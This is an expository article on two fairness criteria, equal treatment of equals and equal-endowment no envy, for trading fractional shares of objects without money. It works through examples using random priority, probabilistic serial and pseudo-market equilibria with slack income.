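# Equal treatment of equals and equal-endowment no envy in exchange economies with shared ownership

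## Shared ownership and the two fairness criteria

Equal treatment of equals (ETE) and equal-endowment no envy (EENE) are fairness criteria for economies in which several people own shares of the same objects, such as houses, rooms or hours, and want to trade those shares without money. ETE requires that two people who own the same shares and rank the objects in the same order receive the same result. EENE requires that two people who own the same shares do not envy each other, even if they rank the objects differently.

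### The model and its two extremes

There are n agents and n objects. Before trade, agent i owns a share ωᵢ(o), between 0 and 1, of each object o, and the list ωᵢ of these shares is the agent's endowment. Each agent's shares add up to one because an agent has use for one object in total, and the shares of each object add up to one across the agents because there is one copy of it. Trade turns the endowments into an allocation, a table p whose row pᵢ, called agent i's allotment, lists the shares that the agent receives. Each row and each column of p also adds up to one.

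Each agent ranks the objects from best to worst, without ties. The ranking is all that anyone knows about the agent's tastes, so no one can tell whether the second-best object is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. There is no money, so an agent who gets a good object cannot compensate one who gets a poor object.

A share can mean several things. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman (2010), in *House Allocation With Fractional Endowments*, interpret half a house as a one-in-two chance of getting it, as half of the time in it, or as the strength of a student's claim to a dormitory room. They also suggest treating each person's chances in an existing lottery as their endowment and looking for trades that improve everyone's chances. Their model is a little more general than the one above because it lets endowments add up to less than one and lets agents be indifferent between houses.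 Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient and fair trading algorithms in market design environments*, add an application in which people exchange hours of work, each offering some skills and wanting others.

Two older models are extreme cases of this one. The first is the housing market, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced in 1974. In Roth and Postlewaite's (1977) restatement, *Weak versus strong domination in a market with indivisible goods*, each trader owns one indivisible good, has only a ranking of the goods, and has no use for a second one. The endowment table therefore has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The second is house allocation, which Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied in 1979. Everybody owns the houses together, and a central planner hands them out. *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2011) gives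 dormitory rooms, parking spaces and offices as everyday examples.

Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Fractional Top Trading Cycle on the Full Preference Domain*, fit house allocation into a model of private shares by letting every agent own 1/n of every house. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman instead set all endowments to zero. Any result is acceptable to an agent who owns nothing, whereas an agent who owns 1/n of every house can insist on doing at least as well as under an equal split. The equal-split version fits here because each agent's shares must add up to one.

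Fractional allocations make it possible to treat identical agents alike. Suppose two sisters inherit two houses, each owning half of each, and both prefer the house by the sea. If the houses are assigned whole, only one sister gets the house by the sea, although nothing in the model distinguishes them. Giving each sister half of each house treats them alike, and they can carry it out by alternating weeks or tossing a coin.

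Alternating weeks is better than tossing the coin because it keeps the sisters equal throughout. The coin gives them equal chances but leaves one of them living inland. In *Fair solutions to the random assignment problem*, Basteck acknowledges that lotteries in general have this limit, since indivisible objects will often make any final outcome unfair, but that a lottery ensures fairness at least before the draw.

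### Comparing two allotments

Agents rank objects but receive mixtures of them, so the model uses stochastic dominance to compare mixtures. For an agent who ranks three houses a, b, c from best to worst, this means comparing how much each allotment contains of a, then of a and b together, then of all three.

| Allotment | Shares of a, b, c | Best house | Two best | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
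| W | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| X | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Y | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

W dominates X because W's running total is at least as large in every column and larger in the first. Neither Y (the second-best house for certain) nor Z (equal shares of the best and the worst) dominates the other, because Z has the larger running total at the best house and Y has the larger one at the two best combined. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman use this pair to show that dominance leaves some allotments unranked.

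In symbols, let Tᵢ(q, k) be the total amount that allotment q contains of agent i's k best objects. Then q dominates r for agent i, written q ≽ᵢ r, if

Tᵢ(q, k) ≥ Tᵢ(r, k) for every k = 1, …, n.

If at least one of these inequalities is strict, the dominance is strict, written q ≻ᵢ r.

Dominance has a second meaning, which explains why economists rely on it. As Basteck points out, one allotment dominates another exactly when the agent would prefer it, or at least like it equally well, under every set of utilities that fits the ranking. A little algebra shows why. Let u₁ > u₂ > … > uₙ be the agent's utilities for the objects, from best to worst. The expected utility of q is

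uₙ + (u₁ − u₂)·Tᵢ(q, 1) + (u₂ − u₃)·Tᵢ(q, 2) + … + (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ)·Tᵢ(q, n − 1).

All the gaps between utilities are positive, so larger running totals raise the sum. Conversely, if q has a smaller running total than r at some k, an agent whose utility gap at that k is large enough prefers r. For example, two agents with the same ranking a, b, c can disagree about Y and Z. An agent with utilities 10, 8 and 0 gets 8 from Y and 5 from Z, while an agent with utilities 10, 2 and 0 gets 2 from Y and 5 from Z.

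### Participation, efficiency and envy

If trade is voluntary, each agent compares the allotment on offer with simply keeping its own shares. An allocation is individually rational if every agent's allotment dominates its endowment:

pᵢ ≽ᵢ ωᵢ for every agent i.

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman justify individual rationality by noting that an agent for whom it holds will always take part, while one for whom it fails may stay away. The condition excludes any exchange that could leave an agent worse off under some utilities consistent with her preferences. For example, an agent who owns house b outright and receives Z in exchange might gain or lose, depending on her unobserved utilities, so the exchange is excluded.

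Efficiency treats doubtful cases the opposite way. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) introduced ordinal efficiency. An allocation p is ordinally efficient if no other allocation p′ has p′ᵢ ≽ᵢ pᵢ for every agent i and p′ⱼ ≻ⱼ pⱼ for at least one agent j. A change counts against p only if it is good for everyone under all utilities. An ordinally efficient allocation may therefore leave room for trades that the agents would welcome if their utilities were known, so Bogomolnaia and Moulin treat ordinal efficiency as weaker than efficiency in expected utility.

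Agent i envies agent j if i's allotment does not dominate j's by i's ranking, that is, if pᵢ ≽ᵢ pⱼ fails. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of envy. Suppose two agents both rank the houses a, b, c, and one holds Y while the other holds Z. Each envies the other because neither allotment dominates the other, even though both agents might refuse to swap. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2019), in *Fairness and efficiency for allocations with participation constraints*, work with known utilities, so envy there means preferring the other agent's allotment, and it could be that neither of these two agents envies the other. The broader definition is useful when only rankings are known, because an allocation free of envy in this sense stays free of it whatever the utilities behind the rankings are.

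Basteck traces the ideal of an envy-free allocation to the economist Jan Tinbergen, who published it in 1946 and credited the physicist Paul Ehrenfest with formulating it in 1925. When agents own different things, however, individual rationality can rule out such an allocation. Suppose agents i and j both rank house h first, and i owns all of it. Individual rationality requires that i keep all of h, since with any less its running total for the best object would fall below one. So j gets none of h and envies i. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman give this example, which requires no special assumption about the other agents or houses.

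Individual rationality and no envy still conflict under shared ownership. If every agent ranks h first, individual rationality requires that each receive at least its initial share of h. These shares add up to one, so none of them can change, and any agent who began with less of h envies those who began with more.

One way to reconcile no envy with individual rationality is to disregard an agent's envy when removing it would violate the other agent's individual rationality. *The probabilistic serial mechanism with private endowments* (Yılmaz, 2010) develops this idea, called no justified envy, for agents who own whole houses. ETE and EENE instead compare only agents who start with the same shares.

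- **Equal treatment of equals (ETE):** if ωᵢ = ωⱼ and agents i and j have the same ranking, then pᵢ = pⱼ.
- **Equal-endowment no envy (EENE):** if ωᵢ = ωⱼ, then pᵢ ≽ᵢ pⱼ and pⱼ ≽ⱼ pᵢ.

EENE is the stronger of the two. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman defend it by arguing that agents with identical endowments bring the same resources to the group, so only their preferences should explain any difference in what they receive. That is a persuasive reason to compare such agents. But EENE does not restrict how someone who owns 49 percent of a house is treated relative to a neighbour who owns 50 percent of it, because their endowments differ (ωᵢ ≠ ωⱼ).

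How much the criteria require depends on who owns what. In Shapley and Scarf's housing market, no two agents have the same endowment, so every allocation satisfies both ETE and EENE. In house allocation with equal splits, all endowments are the same, so EENE rules out all envy, but it no longer conflicts with individual rationality. If an agent's allotment dominates everybody's allotment, it also dominates their average, which is 1/n of each house, the agent's endowment. The hard cases lie between these extremes, where some agents have equal endowments and others do not.

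### The four-owner economy

In *The core in the housing market model with fractional endowments*, Yu and Zhang (2025) constructed an economy of this intermediate kind with four agents and four objects. Each agent owns half of each of two objects.

| Agent | Endowment | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | o2, o1, o4, o3 |
| 2 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | o1, o2, o4, o3 |
| 3 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | o1, o2, o3, o4 |
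| 4 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | o1, o2, o4, o3 |

Agents 1 and 2 are equal owners, and so are agents 3 and 4. All four prefer o1 and o2 to o3 and o4, and disagree only about the order of o1 and o2 and the order of o3 and o4.

Each agent owns half a unit from the better pair, o1 and o2, so individual rationality requires that each receive at least that much from it. The pair contains two units and there are four agents, so everyone receives exactly half a unit from the better pair and half a unit from the worse one. Agent 2 ranks o1 first and owns half of it, so it must keep that half and receives none of o2. Agent 4 ranks o3 last and owns none of it, so it must receive none of o3, and its half unit from the worse pair is all o4. Individual rationality leaves open how agent 2 divides its half unit between o3 and o4, how agent 4 divides its half unit between o1 and o2, and how agents 1 and 3 divide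 their half units within each pair.

If nobody trades, the result is individually rational but not ordinally efficient. Agent 1 prefers o2 to o1 and o4 to o3, while agent 3 prefers o1 to o2 and o3 to o4. If they exchange their entire endowments, each gets an allotment that strictly dominates their original endowment, and agents 2 and 4 lose nothing.

But after that exchange, agent 1 holds half of o4 while agent 2 still holds half of o3, even though agent 2 brought the same shares and also prefers o4 to o3. ETE allows this because the two agents rank o1 and o2 differently, so they are not equals under ETE. EENE does not allow it, because agent 1 now holds one unit in total of agent 2's three best objects (o1, o2 and o4), while agent 2 holds only half a unit.

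Somebody designing a rule for such exchanges will want more than ETE or EENE. The rule should leave no gains from trade unused, and nobody should have a reason to stay out or to misreport a ranking. Agents with different endowments may also have complaints, and groups of agents may be tempted to leave and trade among themselves. An allocation that no group would leave is said to be in the core. The designer must work out which of these further requirements can be combined with ETE, which with EENE, and what must be given up when they conflict.

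## What each criterion asks and how to test for it

Checking an allocation for ETE or EENE requires knowing the endowments, the rankings and the allotments, but not how the agents arrived at the allocation. The check has three steps.

1. Put agents with identical endowments into the same group, and agents whose endowments differ even slightly into different groups.
2. To test ETE, look within each group for agents with the same ranking. Their allotments must be identical, object by object.
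3. To test EENE, take every pair of agents i and j in a group. Add up both allotments in the order of i's ranking and check that Tᵢ(pᵢ, k) ≥ Tᵢ(pⱼ, k) for k = 1, …, n − 1. Then add them up in the order of j's ranking and check that j's totals are at least as large as i's.

The total at k = n is one for every agent, so it needs no check. Each pair must be compared in both directions because i may envy j while j does not envy i. A group of m agents therefore gives m(m − 1)(n − 1) inequalities, and EENE is violated if any of them fails. Yu and Zhang measure i's envy of j by the largest gap Tᵢ(pⱼ, k) − Tᵢ(pᵢ, k), which indicates how serious the failure is.

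A shortcut often finds a violation sooner. If two agents in the same group agree on which k objects are best, even if they rank those objects in different orders, their running totals at k add up the same objects. EENE requires each agent's total to be at least as large as the other's, so the two totals must be equal. Agent 1's exchange with agent 3 in the four-owner economy fails this test because agents 1 and 2 both rank o3 last, but agent 1 ends up with more of the other three objects combined.

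### Why EENE implies ETE, and how ties interfere

The same reasoning proves that EENE implies ETE when rankings are strict. Let agents i and j have the same endowment and the same ranking o₁, …, oₙ. They agree on the k best objects for every k, so EENE requires

Tᵢ(pᵢ, k) = Tᵢ(pⱼ, k) for k = 1, …, n.

An agent's share of oₖ is its total at k minus its total at k − 1 (or its total at 1, for the best object). Equal totals therefore mean equal shares of every object, so pᵢ = pⱼ, as ETE requires.

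The argument also works when two agents' rankings agree only at the top. If i and j rank the same m objects first, in the same order, they get equal shares of each of those objects under EENE, however they rank the rest. In economies without individual endowments, this is a separate criterion called strong equal treatment of equals. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, credit it to Nesterov (2017) and place it between ETE and the absence of envy. Their own criterion, equal treatment of almost equals, concerns agents who rank the objects alike but disagree about whether one of them is worth having. Here agents accept every object, so that criterion reduces to ETE.

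The proof fails if agents can be indifferent between objects. With ties, a running total has to include every object at least as good as a given one, which is how *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) defines it. Subtracting totals then gives only the combined share of tied objects, not the share of each. Suppose two agents each own half of a and half of b and are indifferent between the two objects, and one receives a while the other receives b. Since a and b enter the total together, each agent's total is one and EENE holds. But the allotments differ, so ETE as defined above does not hold.

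In their paper on indifference, Yu and Zhang keep the requirement of identical allotments and list ETE as the weakest of their four fairness criteria, with EENE next. The example shows that this order does not hold when there are ties. It is restored if ETE requires equal welfare instead of equal goods, so that whenever ωᵢ = ωⱼ and the two agents have the same ranking, pᵢ ≽ᵢ pⱼ and pⱼ ≽ᵢ pᵢ. Thomson (2007) defines equal treatment this way in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of fairness criteria in economics, which requires only that agents with the same preferences be indifferent between their bundles. EENE implies this version of ETE because both of its comparisons use the ranking that the two agents share. With strict rankings, the two versions of ETE are equivalent, since two allotments that dominate each other are identical.

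Giving each of the two agents the average of their allotments makes the allotments identical without making anyone worse off. The two agents' totals were equal and stay the same, the others keep what they had, and any agent's allotment that dominated both of the old ones also dominates the average. Equal welfare still seems the more sensible requirement, because if a and b are houses, identical allotments would require two people who do not mind where they live to take turns or toss a coin.

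### Random priority and probabilistic serial

An allocation can satisfy ETE but fail EENE. In one small economy, three agents each own 1/3 of a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c; agent 2 ranks them a, c, b; and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Every allocation satisfies ETE because no two agents have the same ranking, but EENE rules out any envy because all three have the same endowment. Two well-known rules for equal owners give different results in this economy.

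Random priority, also known as random serial dictatorship, orders the agents at random, and each agent in turn takes its best remaining object. With three agents, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6. Amsterdam collects students' rankings of secondary schools and then assigns students by this rule, as Basteck (2025) notes in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*.

| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
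|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | b | a | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Counting the rows gives each agent's allotment as shares of a, b and c: (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) for agent 1, (1/2, 0, 1/2) for agent 2 and (0, 5/6, 1/6) for agent 3.

Random priority satisfies equal treatment of equals (ETE) in every economy of equal owners, because two agents with the same ranking have the same chance of each place in the order and would make the same choices there. It is also individually rational for equal owners. An agent among the first k to choose finds at most k − 1 objects gone, so it gets one of its k best. Each agent has a k/n chance of being among the first k, so its running total at k is at least k/n, which is its total under an equal split.

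In this economy the result is also ordinally efficient. Agents 1 and 2 both rank a first and hold all of it between them, so neither can get more of it unless the other gets less. Agent 3 must keep at least 5/6 of b. Agent 1 must keep at least 2/3 of a and b combined, and so at least 1/6 of b. These amounts use up b, so no other allocation is at least as good for everyone.

Yet agent 1 envies agent 3. Both rank c last, but agent 1 gets it in two of the six orders and agent 3 in only one, so agent 1 holds 2/3 of a unit of a and b combined and agent 3 holds 5/6. Agent 1 competes with agent 2 for its favourite, while b is nearly always still available when agent 3 chooses.

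Probabilistic serial, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed, removes this envy. Aziz and Brandl (2022) describe each object as one unit of food. From time 0 to time 1, every agent eats at the same speed from the remaining object it most prefers. An agent's share of each object is the amount it eats.

| Time | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats | Runs out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
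| 0 to 1/2 | a | a | b | a |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | b | c | b | b |
| 3/4 to 1 | c | c | c | c |

At time 1/2, half of b remains, and two agents finish it at time 3/4. The allotments are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). Compared with random priority, agent 1 gets a twelfth more of b and a twelfth less of c, and the reverse holds for agent 3.

The next table shows the EENE test for both rules. Each cell gives an agent's running totals for the best object and for the two best objects, according to the ranking on the left.

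| Ranking used | Rule | Agent 1's totals | Agent 2's totals | Agent 3's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a, b, c | Random priority | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 5/6 |
| Agent 2: a, c, b | Random priority | 1/2, 5/6 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/6 |
| Agent 3: b, a, c | Random priority | 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/2 | 5/6, 5/6 |
| Agent 1: a, b, c | Probabilistic serial | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 3/4 |
| Agent 2: a, c, b | Probabilistic serial | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/4 |
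| Agent 3: b, a, c | Probabilistic serial | 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2 | 3/4, 3/4 |

In each row, the agent whose ranking is used should have totals at least as large as everyone else's. This fails only in the first row, where agent 1's 2/3 is less than agent 3's 5/6.

Probabilistic serial never leaves envy. Let t be the time when the last of agent i's k best objects runs out. Until then agent i eats only from these objects, so its running total at k is exactly t. No other agent can have eaten more than t in total by that time, and none of those k objects remain afterwards.

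In the three-agent economy, no other allocation is both ordinally efficient and free of envy. Agent 3 cannot hold any of a, since it could trade that share to one of the others for b. Agent 2 cannot hold any of b, since it could trade that share for c. Agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, so EENE gives each of them half of it, and the rest of agent 2's allotment must be half of c. Agents 1 and 3 both rank c last, so they must divide the other half of c equally. Katta and Sethuraman prove that this allocation is still the only one if agent 3 is indifferent between a and b.

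Random priority can also leave gains from trade unused without causing envy. Katta and Sethuraman repeat an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin in which two agents rank four objects a, b, c, d and two others rank them b, a, d, c. Probabilistic serial gives each of the first two half of a and half of c, and each of the others half of b and half of d. Random priority gives each of the first two 5/12 of a, 1/12 of b, 5/12 of c and 1/12 of d, and each of the others 1/12 of a, 5/12 of b, 1/12 of c and 5/12 of d. No agent envies another, but all four would gain if the first two traded their shares of b and d for the others' shares of a and c. Random priority's main attraction is that no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking, whereas under probabilistic serial an agent sometimes can.

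Whether agent 1 would want to swap allotments with agent 3 in the three-agent economy depends on agent 1's utilities, which nobody observes. If agent 1's utility is 1 for a, v for b and 0 for c, its own allotment under random priority is worth 1/2 + v/6 to it and agent 3's is worth 5v/6, so it would want to swap only if v is above 3/4. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) records the general limit on envy under random priority, which is that no agent's allotment is strictly dominated by another's.

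Katta and Sethuraman point out that this weaker condition, weak envy-freeness, neither implies ETE nor is implied by it. Suppose two equal owners both prefer a to b and b to c, and one gets b for certain while the other gets half of a and half of c. Neither allotment dominates the other, so the pair satisfies weak envy-freeness but not ETE.

### Reasons for ETE

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman call ETE a minimal requirement of fairness. It prevents a rule from favouring people for reasons irrelevant to the division, such as their names or places on a list. Letting agents choose in alphabetical order violates ETE, and drawing the order at random restores it.

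ETE is so easy to satisfy that it accomplishes little unless combined with other requirements. Basteck proves that random priority is the only rule that satisfies ETE, ex-post efficiency, and probabilistic monotonicity. Ex-post efficiency means that no assignment the lottery can produce could be changed to help one agent without hurting another. Probabilistic monotonicity means that if preferences change so that everyone ranks their object in some assignment at least as high as before, that assignment must not become less likely. A designer who wants all three properties must therefore accept agent 1's envy in the example above.

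The main weakness of ETE is that it applies only to agents with exactly the same ranking. Ten objects can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a group of equal owners may well contain no two agents to whom ETE applies. Yu and Zhang show why this matters with an example in which agents may own less than one unit in total. Agents P and Q each own half of b. P ranks the objects a, c, b and Q ranks them c, b, a. A third agent owns all of a and will keep it, so in practice P and Q want the same thing, to exchange b for c. A fourth agent owns half of c and would rather have b.

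If agents trade by asking for their favourite available object, Q can exchange its whole half of b for c while P is still asking for a. By the time a is gone, the c that P could have had is gone too. P loses out because it ranked an unattainable object first. ETE permits this because the two rankings differ, but EENE does not. The natural solution is for P and Q each to exchange a quarter of b for a quarter of c.

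### Reasons for EENE, and an objection

EENE rests on the idea that only preferences should explain differences between the allotments of equal contributors. It holds exactly when every agent in a group of equal contributors, if free to pick any of the group's allotments, would be content to pick its own. Only each agent's ranking of the allotments matters, not the utilities behind it. If agent 1 would rather pick agent 3's allotment, agent 1's preferences cannot explain why it has a different one. The test does not involve resentment, and Thomson remarks that a more neutral term than "envy" might be more accurate.

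EENE does not require equal satisfaction. Under probabilistic serial, agent 3 gets 3/4 of its favourite object, b, while agents 1 and 2 each get half of theirs, a. Agent 3 benefits from having a different favourite, but EENE still holds because neither of the others would prefer agent 3's allotment to its own.

It is harder to decide whether an agent may gain because its tastes suit a trading partner. In the four-owner economy, the exchange between agents 1 and 3 combines two trades, o1 for o2 and o3 for o4, and agent 2 would like only the second. An allocation can satisfy both EENE and individual rationality while agent 1 exchanges all of its o1 for o2 (a quarter from agent 3 and a quarter from agent 4), provided that agents 1 and 2 each get a quarter of o4. Agent 1 then keeps all the gains from its unusual taste for o2 and shares with agent 2 only the gains from the second trade.

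One can object that agents 1 and 2 own the same things but offer different ones. Agent 1 gives up its half of o1, which all the others rank first, while agent 2 keeps its half. If an agent's contribution is what it makes available to others, agent 1 contributes more and perhaps deserves more. But agent 1 has already received o2, which it prefers, in return for o1. Giving it all of the available o4 as well would reward it twice for the same concession. This reply is convincing when the trades are separable, as they are here, since agent 3 prefers o3 to o4 and would gain from exchanging them with either agent. The reply would be weaker if agent 3 would give up o4 only as part of a package.

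*Fairness and efficiency for probabilistic allocations with participation constraints* (2019) goes further and accepts some envy between agents with equal endowments. It argues that in one case such envy is not justified, because the exchange needed to remedy it would require shares of an object that one of the agents does not have. On that view, a complaint counts only if some acceptable exchange could settle it, whereas under EENE it counts whether or not such an exchange exists.

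The question underlying this disagreement is how far people should bear the consequences of their tastes. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, distinguishes differences people are responsible for, which can justify a reward or a penalty, from differences they are not responsible for, which call for compensation. His examples include expensive tastes and handicaps. Under EENE, agents bear the cost of wanting what many others want, without compensation.

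That may be reasonable when tastes are a matter of choice, but a ranking does not record the reasons behind it. Suppose two people own equal shares of the same flats and rank them in the same order. Both put the ground-floor flat first, one because she uses a wheelchair and the other because he likes the garden. ETE and EENE both require that they have the same chance of getting that flat.

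## Using prices to remove envy between equal owners

Probabilistic serial leaves no envy among agents who all own the same shares, but it does not depend on endowments, so it can violate individual rationality when endowments differ. In a market, an agent's endowment determines its budget, because the agent sells the endowment at the going prices and spends the income on whatever it likes best. Agents with equal endowments therefore have equal incomes, which is enough to prevent envy between them in a market for ordinary divisible goods.

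Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora trade wine at 2 coins a bottle and flour at 1 coin a kilo. Whatever the prices, Ann spends three quarters of her income on wine, Ben a quarter and Cora half.

| Trader | Owns | Income | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 bottles, 8 kilos | 24 | 9 bottles, 6 kilos |
| Ben | 8 bottles, 8 kilos | 24 | 3 bottles, 18 kilos |
| Cora | 0 bottles, 16 kilos | 16 | 4 bottles, 8 kilos |

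Together the three own 16 bottles and 32 kilos and buy exactly that much, so the market clears. Ben's bundle costs 24 coins. Ann could have bought it but chose a different one, so she does not envy him, and he does not envy her for the same reason. Cora does envy them, but her endowment was worth less than theirs. She always splits her income evenly between the two goods, so she ranks bundles by the product of the two amounts, which is 32 for her bundle and 54 for each of the others.

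In symbols, let π be the list of prices and π·x the cost of a bundle x. If ωᵢ = ωⱼ, then

π·pⱼ ≤ π·ωⱼ = π·ωᵢ,

so agent i could have afforded pⱼ. The argument assumes that both agents face the same prices and that each may buy any bundle it can pay for.

Thomson credits Duncan Foley with introducing no envy into concrete models of allocation in 1967, although Tinbergen had described the ideal earlier. According to *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2020), Foley derived the existence of efficient, envy-free allocations from that of a market equilibrium with equal incomes. Such an equilibrium exists if agents always want more of every good and have convex preferences (roughly, they like mixtures at least as well as extremes). Hal Varian showed in 1974 that efficient, envy-free allocations can exist even when there is no competitive equilibrium.

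### A market for people who want one object

In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) designed a market for agents who each want one object, partly because Harvard College needed a way to assign freshmen to residence halls. The agents own nothing at the start, and an organiser runs the market.

1. Each agent reports a utility for every object.
2. The organiser gives each agent an income of 1 in artificial money, which is worthless outside the market.
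3. At given prices, the organiser buys each agent the affordable allotment with the highest expected utility. Its shares must add up to one. If several allotments tie, the organiser buys the cheapest.
4. The organiser looks for prices at which the demand for every object equals the supply.

If an object costs 2, a share of 0.4 costs 0.8. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that market-clearing prices always exist and that the result is efficient in expected utility. No agent prefers another's allotment to its own, because it could have bought the other's allotment instead.

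In one example, three agents all rank the objects a, b and c in that order. The first two agents have utilities 100, 10 and 0, and the third has utilities 100, 80 and 0. Random priority gives each agent a third of every object, for expected utilities of about 37, 37 and 60. In the market, prices of 2, 1 and 0 balance supply and demand. The first two agents each buy half of a and half of c, the third buys all of b, and expected utilities rise to 50, 50 and 80.

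### An economy with no equilibrium

Hylland and Zeckhauser found that an equilibrium may not exist when this market is extended to agents with endowments by making each agent's income the value of what it owns. In their example, there are one copy of a and two copies of b. Agents 1 and 2 prefer a, and agent 3 prefers b. Each agent owns 1/3 of a copy of a and 2/3 of a copy of b.

If a costs no more than b, agents 1 and 2 can each afford all of a and both demand it, so the market does not clear. If a costs more than b, neither can afford more than the third of a it already owns. Agent 3 buys a whole copy of b, but nobody buys agent 3's third of a, so the market again fails to clear.

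This happens because agent 3 leaves money unspent. It exchanges a third of *a* for a third of *b* and keeps the difference in price because it is satiated, meaning it already has all it wants. In the market for wine and flour, nobody is ever satiated, so everyone spends all their income. Here agents 1 and 2 would each need to exchange a sixth of *b* for a sixth of *a*, and together they are short by exactly the amount agent 3 does not spend.

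Suppose agents 1 and 2 each take half of a and half of b, and agent 3 takes a whole copy of b. This allocation satisfies both individual rationality and EENE. Artificial incomes of 1 support it at prices of 2 for a and 0 for b, but incomes from endowments do not.

Le (2013) proves in *Competitive Equilibrium in the Random Assignment Problem* that an equilibrium exists, without any extra money, if every agent owns a positive share of every object. Hylland and Zeckhauser's example has no equilibrium only because both copies of b must have the same price, whereas Le allows different prices for identical houses. Suppose a costs 2/3, one copy of b costs 1/3 and the other copy is free. Every endowment is then worth 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 each buy half of a and half of the free copy, and agent 3 spends its whole income on the other copy.

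This solution is fragile because agent 3 pays for a copy when an equally good one is free. If agents always chose the cheapest of equally good allotments, as Hylland and Zeckhauser require, agent 3 would want the free copy and the equilibrium would no longer exist. This problem does not arise if agent 3 even slightly prefers the copy it pays for.

Le's condition on endowments is also demanding. In the four-owner economy, each agent owns no share of two of the four objects, so the theorem does not apply. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2020), in *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments*, construct an economy that has no equilibrium, even though each agent owns one whole object and either likes an object or does not. In their economy, chains of agents who want each other's goods connect everyone to everyone else, which would guarantee an equilibrium with ordinary goods and linear utilities.

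### Equilibrium with slack

The general remedy is to give every agent a little extra income, called slack. Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, developed the theory for economies in which there are natural limits to what agents can consume, and cited Hylland and Zeckhauser's model as an example. In the version that Yu and Zhang use, agent i has income

π·ωᵢ + α,

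where α is zero or more and is the same for everyone. The size of α is part of the equilibrium, like the prices.

In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, if a costs 1 and b costs nothing, each endowment is worth 1/3, and α = 1/6 raises each income to 1/2. Agents 1 and 2 can then each buy half of a, while agent 3 takes b and spends nothing. McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, describes this as redistributing the unspent income of satiated agents to the others. All agents can still afford their endowments, so nobody loses expected utility by taking part. Equal owners still have equal incomes, so neither prefers the other's allotment.

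Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2019), in *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium*, instead let the designer choose α between 0 and 1 and set agent i's income at

α + (1 − α)·(π·ωᵢ).

When α = 1, the market is Hylland and Zeckhauser's, with equal incomes, and when α = 0, all income comes from endowments. Echenique and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every α above 0, and that in equilibrium no agent prefers the allotment of another agent with the same endowment.

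The extra income matters even when α is small. In the same example, with α = 1/10, object a costs 1/2 and b is free, so each endowment is worth 1/6. Each agent receives 0.1 in extra income and 0.15 from its endowment, which together buy half of a. As α falls towards zero, prices fall too, and the extra income approaches half of the income from endowments, because agents 1 and 2 always need enough money to go from a third of a to a half.

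This formula can also violate individual rationality slightly, since agents receive only part of the value of what they own. McLennan describes two agents who both prefer object 1 to object 2, where one owns a third of object 1 and the other two thirds. Individual rationality requires that they keep what they have, but they end up with 0.35 and 0.65 of object 1 when α = 1/10, and half each when α = 1. Echenique and colleagues show that the designer can make such losses as small as they like by choosing a suitable α. Giving every agent the full value of their endowment plus the same slack avoids these losses. In another paper, Echenique and colleagues use incomes that depend on prices to obtain their fairness notion for agents with different endowments.

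### Why envy can remain

The equal-income argument shows that agents prefer their own allotments under the utilities used in the market, but EENE requires this to hold under every set of utilities that fits the agents' rankings.

In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, three agents with equal claims share the ranking a, b, c but receive different allotments. This violates EENE and even ETE, although each agent likes its own allotment best. If the organiser knows the utilities, the violation is hardly a fault, because identical allotments would make all three agents worse off.

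A designer who knows only the rankings could assign one utility to everyone's best object, another to everyone's second-best and a third to everyone's worst. In the economy used earlier to compare random priority with probabilistic serial, agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. All three have equal endowments. The following table gives market equilibria for two choices of utilities, with incomes set to 1.

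| Utilities, best to worst | Prices of a, b, c | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 5/3, 4/3, 0 | 2/5, 1/4, 7/20 | 3/5, 0, 2/5 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |

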